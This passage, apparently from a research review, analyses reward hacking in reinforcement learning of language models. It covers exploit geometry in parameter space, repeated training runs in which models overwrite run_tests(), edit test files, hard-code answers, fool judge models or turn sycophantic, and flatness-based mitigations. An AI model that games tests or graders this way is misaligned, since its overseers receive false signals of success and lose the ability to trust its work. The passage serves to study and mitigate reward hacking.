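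An exploit may be a single string that loses its reward if one character changes, yet still occupy a broad, flat region of parameter space. At p = 0.999, lowering θ by 1 lowers expected reward by only 0.0017Δ, compared with 0.23Δ at p = 0.5. An honest policy at p = 0.001 is just as flat, so low sharpness at the end of training is weak evidence of how hard the exploit was to find.

Hit rate and volume can also differ greatly in this example. Suppose the starting model has p = 0.001, which puts θ at about −6.9, and we measure volume by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to θ. Only about 2.5 in a trillion of the resulting policies use the exploit more than half the time, a volume of 2.5 × 10^−12. Yet the hit rate is 100%, because the slope is positive everywhere and exact gradient ascent therefore reaches the exploit from every starting point. If the noise is five times as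 large, the volume rises to about 8% and the hit rate doesn't change.

The first plateau exists because the agent generates its own data. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) shows that, for a policy like this one, the slope is p(1 − p) in reinforcement learning but 1 − p in supervised learning, where someone supplies examples of the behaviour. At p = 0.001, the supervised slope is a thousand times as steep, which helps explain why a small share of cheating examples in fine-tuning data can have such a large effect. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows more generally that, for policies that store a separate number for each action in each state, the slope for an action is proportional to its probability times its advantage.

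Full-sized networks have the same difficulty. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes when the reward barely varies across the model's outputs, even if the average reward is far from its maximum. A short supervised phase on as few as 1% of the inputs could be enough for reinforcement learning to make progress.

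Real policies have more than two options, which can delay an exploit or prevent it from taking hold. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) shows that when a policy almost always takes one inferior action, actions worse than that one can reinforce it and initially make the best action less likely. The policy can then take exponentially long to escape the inferior action. Schaul and colleagues found a related effect between tasks that share weights, where progress on one can set back another until the first is nearly learned. A run that starts out learning honest solutions may therefore make an exploit less likely, even though the exploit would eventually earn more reward.

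### Exploits that need several steps

Suppose an extreme exploit needs five independent steps and earns a reward only after the last. If the model takes each step with 1% probability, the whole chain has a probability of 10^−10. Even 100 million rollouts would have only about a 1% chance of containing it. If each step earned its own reward, training could find the first step within about 100 rollouts, make it common, and then do the same for the next. The search would take perhaps thousands of rollouts instead of ten billion.

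In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for a small transformer that must apply a series of operations in the right order and earns a reward only for the correct final answer. Training succeeds on short series. Beyond a critical length, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small, although supervised feedback on each step overcomes this problem.

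They also found that training does not need a separate reward for each step. If the training set mixes short and long problems without large gaps in length, learning each length makes the next one learnable. If the gaps are large, progress stalls for long periods and then jumps. A set of tasks with increasingly difficult loopholes could make harder exploits learnable in the same way, and researchers have deliberately built such curricula to lead models toward reward tampering. The theorem does not cover exploits, because it assumes that wrong sequences almost never reach the right answer.

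The conjunction argument is weakest where it assumes that the steps are independent. Suppose the model produces a plan to disable the grader once in 100,000 rollouts, and each of the plan's five steps then has a 90% chance of success. The chain's probability is then about 6 × 10^−6, roughly 59,000 times the earlier figure. Greater skill also raises the probability. If each step succeeds half the time, the chain succeeds about 3% of the time. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect long exploits to be rare in models that neither plan nor act reliably, but a much weaker reason to expect this of capable agents.

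### Measured reward surfaces

*Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022) plots reward directly against the weights for 27 standard environments, including simple control problems, simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers took the best checkpoint from each training run, moved its weights in two random directions and measured the average reward at each point. They scaled each move to the size of the weights it changed, which reduces the scale problem that affects measures of sharpness.

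The easy control problems had broad maxima that often filled the whole plot. Games with sparse rewards, where the agent rarely scores, mostly had large flat regions with spiky, noisy maxima. In Montezuma's Revenge, Solaris and Venture, the plots showed nearby maxima that the agent had not found during training. When Sullivan and colleagues repeated the work with 18 seeds in each of four environments, the surfaces within each environment looked very similar. Separate runs may therefore reach regions of similar shape even if those regions are not large.

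Measuring reward along random directions can also make the reward surface look less steep than it is. Sullivan and colleagues often found cliffs along the gradient, where the reward holds steady or rises for a short distance and then drops sharply.

None of these plots shows an exploit, and two random directions reveal little about a parameter space with so many dimensions. The agents in most of the sparse games also played badly, so even the peaks were weak policies. But the flat regions fit the one-parameter model's picture before an exploit is discovered, and the spikes show where that model may fail afterwards. In the model, a learned exploit always ends up on a plateau, but an exploit that needs a long and precise sequence of steps may not. If each of five steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds 95% of the time, but a small change in the weights that lowers each step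 to 80% cuts the sequence's success rate to 33%.

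## Repeated training runs: how often the exploit appears

In 2025 and 2026, several groups repeated their training with different seeds, using small language models and mostly coding tasks. When nothing penalised the exploit, most runs ended with the model using it. But the proportion varied widely with the prompt, the problems, the training settings and the starting model, which limits what we can infer from it about the exploit itself.

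### Ten runs with one visible test

Jiang and colleagues rebuilt a task from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 paper by Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues. The model sees a programming problem and one test, while the remaining tests stay hidden. It earns 1 point for passing the visible test, minus 0.003 for every 100 characters of code. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on this task ten times, for 120 steps each, and evaluated each trained model on 60 problems.

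Seven of the ten models hacked, and they were the only ones that learned to score well. They passed the visible test on 90% to 100% of the problems, but each passed the full set of tests on only one problem. Two other models collapsed and passed nothing. The tenth passed the visible test on 5 of the 60 problems (8%) and solved none in full. It counted as honest under the scoring rule because a model counts as a hacker only if its visible pass rate exceeds its full pass rate by more than 30 points.

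Ten runs is a small sample. Seven of them hacked, which gives a 95% interval of about 40% to 89% for the hacking rate if the runs are independent. The other three never learned to score, and excluding them leaves seven hacks in seven runs, with an interval of 65% to 100%. The second interval is more relevant to a developer who would discard collapsed runs anyway.

The length penalty may have mattered more than its size suggests. When all eight attempts at a problem pass, their rewards differ only because of length, and GRPO magnifies those differences when it divides by the standard deviation. A program that returns the listed answer is usually shorter than one that solves the problem.

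Jiang and colleagues repeated the ten runs with a monitor that estimated from the model's internal activations whether the model had answered truthfully, and subtracted up to 10 points if it had not. Two runs hacked, compared with seven without the monitor, while one collapsed and seven were labelled honest. One of the two hacking runs only just crossed the threshold, with a gap of 33 points. The average share of problems solved in full rose from about 1% to 29%. If the penalty had no effect on hacking, a difference this large in the number of hacking runs would still occur in about 7% of such experiments, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

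### Permission to cheat

In their main experiments, Jiang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-8B on problems where it could read the tests but not change them. Without a penalty, between 82% and 91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats, depending on the training settings.

These figures are cheating rates averaged across runs, so they don't show what share of runs learned the exploit. An average of 50% could mean that every run cheats half the time or that half the runs cheat all the time. With a weak monitor penalty, for instance, five continued runs averaged 41% cheating, with an interval from 1% to 80%. That wide interval suggests that some runs cheated almost always and others almost never.

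The prompt is a bigger problem for interpreting the 82% to 91% figures. It instructed the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary" and stated that a program which recognises the example inputs and prints the expected outputs counts as success, so a model that hard-codes answers is following instructions. We can still call hard-coding an exploit, because the resulting programs fail the hidden tests, but it is weak evidence that models start cheating unprompted.

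Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B took shortcuts in about 22% of its attempts under this prompt. An earlier prompt, which said only that the tests were read-only, produced no cheating in 160 attempts. In a larger pool with a neutral prompt, the model cheated in 37 of 4,000 attempts (0.9%), all on 10 of the 125 problems. The two results are reasonably consistent, since at a rate of 0.9%, 160 attempts would contain no cheating about a quarter of the time. These rates were measured before training, so we don't know what the hit rate would have been after training with the neutral prompt. A run of 960 rollouts would probably still include the exploit, but only on a few problems.

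Permission made no such difference when the model could edit the tests. When Jiang and colleagues removed the words "by any means necessary" from that prompt, the model took shortcuts in 19.5% of its attempts, compared with 16.3% before. Nearly all the shortcuts were edits to the tests. The prompt still mentioned that the model could rewrite both files, and this seems to have been enough to lead it to take shortcuts.

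### Overwriting the tests

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) set out to study hacking without this kind of encouragement. The prompt in their coding environment mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model's answer defines a function with that name, the model's version replaces the real one, though the prompt doesn't mention this possibility. There is no length penalty, and an overwritten test earns the same reward as a correct solution.

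*Steering RL Training* (2025), by the same researchers, describes an earlier version. Before training, Qwen3-4B overwrote the function, or tried to, in 0.09% of rollouts, which is about once every four steps at 256 rollouts per step. All three seeds trained without any countermeasure were hacking within about 80 to 100 steps. On evaluation problems, the trained models hacked 79% of the time.

In the 2026 paper, Wong and colleagues trained models with ten seeds for 400 steps, or about 102,000 rollouts per run. They counted a run as hacking once its hacking responses outnumbered its correct ones. On hard problems, of which the starting model solved about 20%, all ten runs hacked. On an easier set, of which it solved about 49%, six of the ten did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average.

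Wong and colleagues continued the runs on easier problems to 800 steps in case they had needed more time, but the hacking rate barely changed. Some runs therefore seem to have settled on honest solutions, even though the exploit was still available and earned just as much reward. We would expect this from GRPO, which reinforces an exploit most strongly when the honest attempts in the same group fail. The counts alone are weak evidence for an effect of difficulty, since a gap as large as 10 versus 6 would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The delay in onset is much stronger evidence, and Lyu and colleagues' paired experiments with judge models also support such an effect.

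The intervals for all these counts are wide:

| Setting | Starting model | Runs that hacked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One visible test | Qwen3.5-4B | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |
| One visible test, monitor penalty | Qwen3.5-4B | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| Test overwriting, hard problems | Qwen3-4B | 10 of 10 | 72–100% |
| Test overwriting, easier problems | Qwen3-4B | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Test overwriting, 2025 version | Qwen3-4B | 3 of 3 | 44–100% |

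A hit rate also depends on what counts as the same exploit. The models in the 2025 experiments found many ways to overwrite run_tests(). Some wrote a function that returned immediately, some printed the test values without checking them, and some wrote false tests to match their own wrong answers. The hit rate is 100% if we count these as one exploit, but it could be much lower for any one of them. The 100% figure therefore describes the basin of attraction for a family of related behaviours.

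Wong and colleagues also built an environment in which the exploit scores lower than honest behaviour. The model answers medical questions, half of which come with a leading question that suggests a wrong diagnosis. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns half a point. Training still made the model more sycophantic, and it agreed with wrong suggestions over 20 percentage points more often than models trained without the half-point. The exploit can't be the highest-scoring behaviour overall, but it is the best option on questions the model can't answer. Training can therefore reach an exploit reliably even when a higher-scoring honest policy exists.

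### The same loophole with different training settings

The largest set of repeated runs comes from *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026). Deng and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models 325 times, using 33 recipes and usually about ten seeds per recipe. A recipe is the starting model, the order of the problems and settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step). Most runs used the test-overwriting loophole. The researchers recorded the onset of hacking, defined as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack.

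The initial hacking rate did not determine the onset of hacking. In one comparison by Deng and colleagues, a model that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the halfway mark than one that hacked less. The onset also moved when they kept the starting model fixed and changed the training recipe. Hacking began earlier with more rollouts per problem, as the discovery formula suggests. It also began earlier when problems were sorted from easy to hard than with many other orders, perhaps because the hardest problems then come together, when few honest attempts can compete with a hack. Deng and colleagues also used a simulator to pick four orders expected to delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later with these than with four ordinary orders.

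Chance also strongly affected when the exploit appeared. For each of eight training recipes, Deng and colleagues repeatedly split ten runs into two groups of five. The two groups' median onsets differed by 24% on average. A single training run is therefore a poor guide to another run with the same settings.

These onset times don't translate directly into hit rates, because Deng and colleagues assign the final step as the onset of any run that never reaches the halfway mark. One recipe used a learning rate of 0.00003 instead of the usual 0.00007. In every split of its ten runs into two groups of five, the groups agreed exactly, as they would if none of the runs had reached the halfway mark. Some might have reached it with longer training, but the same starting model did reach it on the same problems at the higher learning rate.

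A change to the training objective can have an even larger effect. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* adds a KL penalty on the prompt alone, which discourages changes to the model's predictions for the task text but does not penalize changes to its answers. On three tasks, the hack rate stayed under 3% with the penalty, while ordinary training with the same loophole and reward produced rates of up to 100%.

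Deng and colleagues' smaller experiment, with 20 runs, also shows that training can favor some exploits over others. The model could earn full reward by passing only the examples in the problem statement. Before training, most programs that passed only the examples were ordinary wrong solutions, and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate. An ordinary wrong solution passes the examples by luck, whereas hard-coding works on every problem, so each success with it probably makes success on other problems more likely.

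### Different starting models

Changing the seed doesn't change the starting point, so researchers have to use different models to test whether training leads to an exploit from many starting points. Khalifa and colleagues used eight models in their number game, where a model can solve an arithmetic puzzle honestly or change the files that define and check it.

With direct reinforcement learning, two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzle. If the eight were independent draws from a population of models, the 95% interval for the share that learn to hack would be 7% to 59%. But six are Qwen models and two are Llama models, so they are probably not independent. Khalifa and colleagues also report no repeated seeds, so some of the difference between models could be luck.

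They then fine-tuned all six honest models on the worked examples with 1.2% cheating. The examples came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, which cheated unprompted when it failed to find a solution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B went on to hack in over 96% of their final answers. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, and two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20%.

A control run suggests that the cheating examples caused the hacking. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. With the cheating examples left in, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B solved fewer puzzles honestly as hacking spread. Their honest policies were therefore unstable, because training moved the models away from working solutions once they could find the exploit.

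Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained cheating. Hacking appeared sooner when the share was larger. Llama-3.2-3B ended with a hacking rate near 80% at all three shares. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B ended at about 19% and 40%, respectively, with the 5% share, and at about 45% to 52% with the larger shares.

The proportion of cheating examples in the fine-tuning data seems to matter more than their number. The original set contained about 187 among 15,599 (1.2%), and Llama-3.2-3B's hack rate stayed below 20% after fine-tuning on it. The 5% set contained only 100, but the same model's hack rate reached 80%. Fine-tuning can also make an exploit less frequent. Qwen2.5-3B hacked on about 60% of problems when trained with reinforcement learning alone, but on only about 19% when first fine-tuned on the 5% set. The honest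 examples in that set probably improved its arithmetic enough that cheating increased reward less, although single runs can't establish this.

In this game, the two models settled on different exploits and used almost no others. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct changed the target number in all of its hacks, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct removed the check from the test file in more than 99.9% of its hacks. Judging by behaviour, the models ended in different regions of parameter space, which is obscured by saying that both "found the exploit".

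These regions are probably linked to other kinds of cheating. Khalifa and colleagues trained three models on the number game, then gave them ordinary programming problems with visible tests. Among the solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated had risen from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models now cheated by hard-coding answers, which the number game had not rewarded.

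EleutherAI found a similar dependence on the model family, using about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. In fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models generalized hacking from one problem to another much more readily than the Qwen 3 models did. EleutherAI's Qwen models also progressed slowly toward hacking in reinforcement learning, but Wong and colleagues saw the exploit in all ten runs with a model from that family, so the model family alone isn't enough to predict how often the exploit appears.

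Model size doesn't predict reward hacking well either. Khalifa and colleagues cite *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, a 2022 paper by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt, for the idea that models discover loopholes in flawed rewards as they become more capable, but their own results only partly fit this. The two models with the highest hacking rates after fine-tuning were among the largest they tested, but Llama-3.1-8B, also among the largest, had a lower rate. With direct reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-parameter model hacked while Qwen3-8B did not.

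### From hit rate to basin volume

Ten hits in ten runs show that the exploit has a large basin of attraction from one starting model, with one reward and one recipe. These hit rates are real and important, but I don't think they show that the exploit fills a large part of parameter space, an inference the broad view often relies on.

Different seeds change the order of the problems and the random choices made during sampling, but every run in such an experiment begins at the same point. If the reward slopes toward the exploit from that point, all the runs will reach it, however small a region it occupies. The one-parameter policy described earlier had a hit rate of 100%, although the exploit filled only a few trillionths of the volume around the starting point.

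The experiments with different recipes show the same thing in real networks. Under a fixed probability measure, such as random noise of a given size around Qwen3-4B, the exploit's volume depends only on which weights produce the behaviour, not on the learning rate, the order of the problems or a penalty applied during training. Yet changing these things moved the onset of hacking by a factor of about two, and in some cases cut the hack rate from as much as 100% to almost nothing. Since the onset and the hack rate varied this much while the volume stayed fixed, neither can be a measurement of the volume.

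*Steering RL Training*, Deng and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues all used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin matrices. The end points that such a run can reach, whether honest or exploiting, lie in a subset of parameter space that has zero volume in the full space. The region around an exploiting end point may still be large, but we can't determine this by counting end points.

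Suppose one researcher thinks the exploit fills a tenth of the parameter space near the starting model, and another thinks it fills a trillionth. If both expect the reward to slope toward the exploit, both predict that ten out of ten training runs will end there, so that result gives neither a reason to revise their estimate. But someone who thinks the region is tiny and that training lands in regions roughly in proportion to their volume would have to give up one of those beliefs.

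We could reasonably reject the idea that the exploit occupies a tiny region if we knew that training behaves like random sampling. Mingard and colleagues found a near match between the two, but their result doesn't establish that the match holds when an exploit scores higher than honest work and the model starts from pretrained weights.

A low hit rate also doesn't show that an exploit occupies a small volume of parameter space. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct directly produced an honest model, but the model had probably cheated rarely or never before, so training had nothing to amplify until the cheating examples introduced the behaviour.

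Repeated runs have so far provided very little evidence about extreme exploits. Every exploit in these experiments takes a few lines of code or a few sentences, and training rewards it at once. Even overwriting run_tests(), which gives the model control of its own grade, is a single short step. The samples are also far too small to show that an exploit is rare. If an exploit never appears in ten runs, its true rate could still be as high as 28%. Lowering that limit to below 1% would take about 380 runs in which the exploit never appeared, more than the 325 runs that Deng and colleagues spread over all 33 of their recipes.

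## Curvature at hacking policies and training that favours flat regions

Several groups have examined the reward surface around exploits directly, because the number of runs that end in an exploit is a poor guide to its shape. They report that the surface is steeper where models hack. They have also trained models to prefer flat regions, and in some experiments those models hack much less. These results are the most direct evidence that exploits are narrow in the sense of sharpness, meaning that the proxy reward falls quickly when the weights move. The reduction in hacking looks real, but the inference that exploits are sharp is much weaker, because a policy may cross a steep region on its way to an exploit and then settle in a flat one.

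### From flat weights to an accurate reward

Ackermann and colleagues argue that training should favour flat maxima. They reason that a maximum that is flat in parameter space gives a policy that is robust in action space, meaning that small changes to its outputs barely change the proxy reward. They also argue that a robust policy stays where the proxy is accurate.

*Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) links changes in a policy's weights to changes in its actions. The policies it studies compute an average action for each situation and add random noise. A small shift ε in the weights moves the average action by about Jε, where the Jacobian matrix J measures how strongly each weight affects each part of the action. If the reward stays constant for every weight shift up to length E, it also stays constant for every action shift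 those weight shifts produce.

Lee and Yoon say the tolerated action shifts are no larger than ‖J‖E, where ‖J‖ is the most that J can stretch a shift. This is an upper limit, and a guaranteed tolerance would depend on the least that J can stretch a shift. If J stretches shifts by factors from 0.1 to 10 and E is 0.01, the upper limit is 0.1, but the policy is only certain to tolerate action shifts of up to about 0.001.

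Lee and Yoon's experiments support the link between flatness and robustness to noise. They trained simulated robots with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which moves the weights a short distance in the direction that hurts the reward most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. For HalfCheetah, a running robot, this cut the largest curvature from about 15,200 to 276. When they then added noise to the robot's actions, the SAM-trained policy lost 24% of its reward, compared with 69% for the ordinary one. SAM also lost less reward when they added random noise to the reward during training. These tests don't show that training for flatness avoids exploits, because an exploit earns its undeserved reward every time, whereas random noise favours no particular behaviour.

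Ackermann and colleagues connect robust actions to an accurate proxy by considering pairs of outputs that the policy produces for the same prompt. A pair is sharp if the two outputs are at most a distance δ apart but their proxy rewards differ by more than K. A flat maximum limits the slope of the proxy reward at the average action, and if the proxy is smooth, the slope can't grow quickly nearby. Sharp pairs can then occur only when random noise moves at least one output far from the average action, which is rare.

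They measure the proxy's accuracy with the Bradley–Terry loss, the usual training loss for reward models. The Bradley–Terry model turns a reward gap x into a probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring output, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The loss is large when the proxy gave a low probability to the rater's actual choice. Suppose the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. The true rewards in a sharp pair then differ by at most Lδ, so if K is larger than Lδ, the proxy exaggerates the difference. Ackermann and colleagues prove that

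excess loss ≥ 2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² P(S)

- The excess loss is the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss minus the loss that the true reward would have.
- K is the gap in proxy reward that makes a pair sharp.
- Lδ is the largest gap in true reward possible at that distance.
- P(S) is the probability that two outputs sampled from the policy form a sharp pair.

For example, if K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P(S) = 0.1, then σ(K) is 0.881 and σ(Lδ) is 0.622, so the excess loss is at least 2 × 0.258² × 0.1, or about 0.013. This is small compared with the loss of 0.693 from guessing every preference at random. Even if all pairs were sharp and the gap in proxy reward were unlimited, the bound could not exceed 0.5.

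The inequality implies that a proxy is inaccurate when there are many sharp pairs, but not that it is accurate when there are none. At a flat maximum, P(S) is close to zero, so the bound only requires the excess loss to be at least about zero, which is always true. Flatness therefore removes one source of error, but the proxy can still be inaccurate for other reasons.

The assumptions also fit language models poorly. The proof requires continuous actions and a true reward that changes gradually, but in arithmetic, changing a final answer from 42 to 43 can take the true reward from 1 to 0. Honest answers are then as sharp as any exploit. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest measuring distance by meaning instead of spelling, for example in the model's internal representations. Under such a measure, two wrong answers that differ only in formatting are close together,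 so the proxy reward jumps between them if a judge accepts just one. Researchers could test the assumption by choosing a distance measure in advance and counting how often the true reward jumps between neighbouring honest answers. If it jumps about as often as the proxy does between neighbouring exploits, the theory gives no reason to expect exploits to be sharper.

### Gradient spikes during training

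Ackermann and colleagues tested the theory on a Pythia 1B language model that summarises Reddit posts. A large reward model stood in for the true reward and labelled the data used to train a smaller one, which served as the proxy. For each checkpoint of the language model, they shifted the weights in 32 random ways and recorded the largest drop in proxy reward. They also recorded the gradient norm and the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss on the language model's current outputs.

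The same pattern appeared within each stage of the run. The gradient norm spiked while the reward rose quickly. After the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness and the proxy's error all fell together. In a separate experiment, a model was trained on a judge model's scores to answer school mathematics problems. Its gradient norm rose as it began to fool the judge and its true accuracy collapsed.

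These measurements show that reward hacking can begin in a steep region, but not that it ends in one. In the one-parameter policy described earlier, the slope peaks when p, the probability of using the exploit, is 0.5, and it nearly vanishes once the policy has switched to the exploit. The proxy's error on pairs of outputs would also peak and then fall, because a pair mixes an exploit with an honest answer half the time at p = 0.5 but only 0.2% of the time at p = 0.999. The gradient norm and the error would therefore rise and fall together even if the policy ended up exploiting the proxy permanently.

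A hacking model may also have a large gradient just because it has started to write unusual text. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) links the sharpness of an update to the model's confidence in each token. Choosing an improbable token produces a larger gradient than choosing one the model was almost sure to write. In the judge experiment, the exploit consisted of surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, and their contribution to the gradient should shrink once the model writes them confidently.

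To tell whether the spike comes from the switch to the exploit or from the exploit itself, researchers would have to keep training after the model has fully adopted the exploit. If the gradient norm and the sharpness stay high once the proxy reward has levelled off, the exploit itself is sharp. If both fall to the level of an honest model with the same proxy reward, the spike came only from the transition.

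The 32 random shifts are also a weak test of sharpness. In a space with a billion dimensions, a random shift typically has only about 1/30,000 of its length along any one direction, so it will almost always miss a single steep direction. Measuring along the steepest direction avoids this problem.

### Steepest directions in GPT-2

*Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, a forum post, measured along the steepest direction. Its agents were built from GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They continued a sentence about existential philosophers, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive text. In the hackable version, the reward also rose by 1 every time the text contained "Nietzsche", and the agents learned to repeat the word over and over.

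The post examined ten ordinary agents for each kind of reward. For each agent, it computed the top eigenvector of the Hessian, which is the direction where the training objective curves most strongly, and shifted the weights both ways along it. Close to the trained weights, hacking and non-hacking agents had similar curvature. Under larger shifts, the hacking agents appeared to be on a larger peak in the objective than the others.

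The contrast was much clearer in the post's test that shifted only the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities. The objective barely changed for non-hacking agents, but for hacking agents it dropped steeply on one side. This makes sense for a one-word exploit, because a small change in the last layer can raise or lower that word's probability everywhere. An exploit that requires planning might depend much more on earlier layers.

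This comparison's main weakness is that the hackable reward had no ceiling. The ordinary sentiment score ranged from about −0.5 to 0.5, while repeating the bonus word could earn many points. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the reward surface ten times as steep without changing the policy at any setting of the weights. A higher-reward exploit can therefore look sharper even if it persists under the same shifts in the weights. According to the post, the heights of its curves can't be compared across runs, because the way training calculates advantages keeps changing.

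A fairer measure would be the distance the weights can move before the agent loses half the reward it gained in training. Researchers could also cap the reward. The post's main experiment did this, giving 1.0 to any text containing the bonus word and about 0.5 to the most positive honest text, but the curvature measurements used the uncapped version.

The main experiment also tested a training method that discourages any token that looks much better than the alternatives. The bonus word appeared in 26% of outputs from 50 agents trained this way, compared with 85% for 50 ordinary agents. The method doesn't measure flatness in the weights, and it suits one-token exploits. A commenter on the post asked whether it would still work if the exploit needed two tokens.

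### Training for flatness

Ackermann and colleagues first reduced sharpness indirectly, by changing the KL penalty, which normally keeps a policy close to the starting model. With reference resets, the current policy periodically becomes the new reference for the penalty. For Pythia 1B on the summarisation task, this raised the share of summaries that beat a human-written one from 62.2% to 78.1%, measured with the large reward model. Resets also helped two of the three other models they tried, but Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them.

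Resets might work simply by weakening the penalty. With a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by exp(R/β), where R is the proxy reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. After k rounds with resets, the total factor is exp(kR/β), the same as for a single round with a penalty of weight β/k. If only the final optimum mattered, a single round with this weaker penalty would work as well as resets.

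In practice, resets did better. At the point where the two methods should have matched, their proxy rewards were roughly similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. None of the fixed penalties that Ackermann and colleagues tried did as well as resets, and a penalty that weakened on a schedule closed only part of the gap. This is good evidence that the path training takes matters as well as the strength of the penalty, but flatness isn't the only possible explanation. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the advantage over the schedule to resets keeping the policy near a good region that it found earlier, and such a region need not be flat.

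Their more direct method, gradient regularization, subtracts a cost for steepness from the reward. Training then maximises

J(θ) − γ‖∇J(θ)‖²

where J(θ) is the average proxy reward at weights θ, ∇J(θ) is its gradient and γ sets the strength of the cost. At each step, the method computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again. The change between the two gradients indicates which way to move to make the surface less steep.

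They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version a program checked the answers, with extra reward for correct formatting. In the other, the model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct judged them on a scale from 1 to 5, even though it could see the right answer. The figures give the true accuracy on new problems:

| Training | 0.5B model, program | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, program | 1.5B model, judge |
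|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the larger model ended up far worse than before training, because it had learned to get high scores from the judge instead of solving problems. Gradient regularization prevented most of this damage. The smaller model's results are averages over three seeds, and the difference of about 20 points between gradient regularization and none is large compared with the variation between seeds. The larger model's results are from a single seed.

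Part of the benefit may be unrelated to exploits, since gradient regularization also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points when a program checked the answers and there was less to exploit. The much larger gain with the judge suggests that gradient regularization also reduces hacking. The comparison with the KL penalty is less certain, because Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either method for these tasks, and a stronger KL penalty might have prevented more hacking of the judge.

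In another test, on general instructions, gradient regularization gave the best results for all three model sizes. For the largest, 3-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference answers was 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole procedure three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. There, reference resets did slightly better than gradient regularization when the reward model was most accurate. We would expect this result if gradient regularization helps mainly by avoiding the reward model's errors.

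To save time, Ackermann and colleagues compute both gradients from the same rollouts. But shifting the weights would also change how often the model produces each output, and reusing the rollouts leaves out this effect. In the one-parameter policy, nothing remains once this effect is omitted, so the steepness penalty would have no influence. Larger networks are less simple, but the penalty used in practice is clearly not the exact one in the formula.

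Ackermann and colleagues compared the options on the summarisation task with one seed each. Reusing rollouts gave a win rate of 58.4% at its best setting, against 53.0% for sampling new ones and 54.6% for a statistical correction. They attribute the lower win rate with new rollouts to extra noise in the gradient estimates. That may well be right, but the version closest to the theory did not work best, so better results alone can't confirm that flatness was the cause. A more convincing test would measure the sharpness of the finished models with fresh rollouts and check whether the flatter ones hack less.

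### Sharp rewards for images

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) reports similar findings for image generators. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image in many small steps, and a reward model then scores how much people would like the image. Kim and Sim treat reward hacking as a kind of adversarial attack, in which tiny changes to an image raise its score without making the image better.

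One study measured sharpness as how far the training reward falls under the worst small change to an image. During fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the images' scores from two other reward models tended to fall as this sharpness rose, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. This sharpness describes narrowness among the model's outputs, not among its weights. The correlations were also calculated over the course of training, and any quantity that rises steadily will correlate negatively with any that falls steadily.

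The training experiments are more informative because they test images and weights separately. Kim and Sim maximised the reward after the worst small change to the image, the weights, or both. With a training method called AlignProp, changing only the weights raised the score from ImageReward, one of the independent reward models, from 0.03 to 0.51. Changing only the images raised it to 0.45, and changing both raised it to 0.53. With another method, DRTune, changing only the weights barely raised the score (0.84 to 0.85), so the benefit of flatness in the weights depends on the training method.

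With AlignProp, flat training also raised the proxy reward, from about 25 to 32. If hacking means climbing a sharp peak that is higher than its surroundings, flat training should improve the images but lower the proxy reward somewhat. The ordinary AlignProp run seems to have got stuck at a low proxy reward, and the other scorers rated its images only slightly higher than the originals. Flat training may therefore have improved optimisation as well as steering the model away from exploits.

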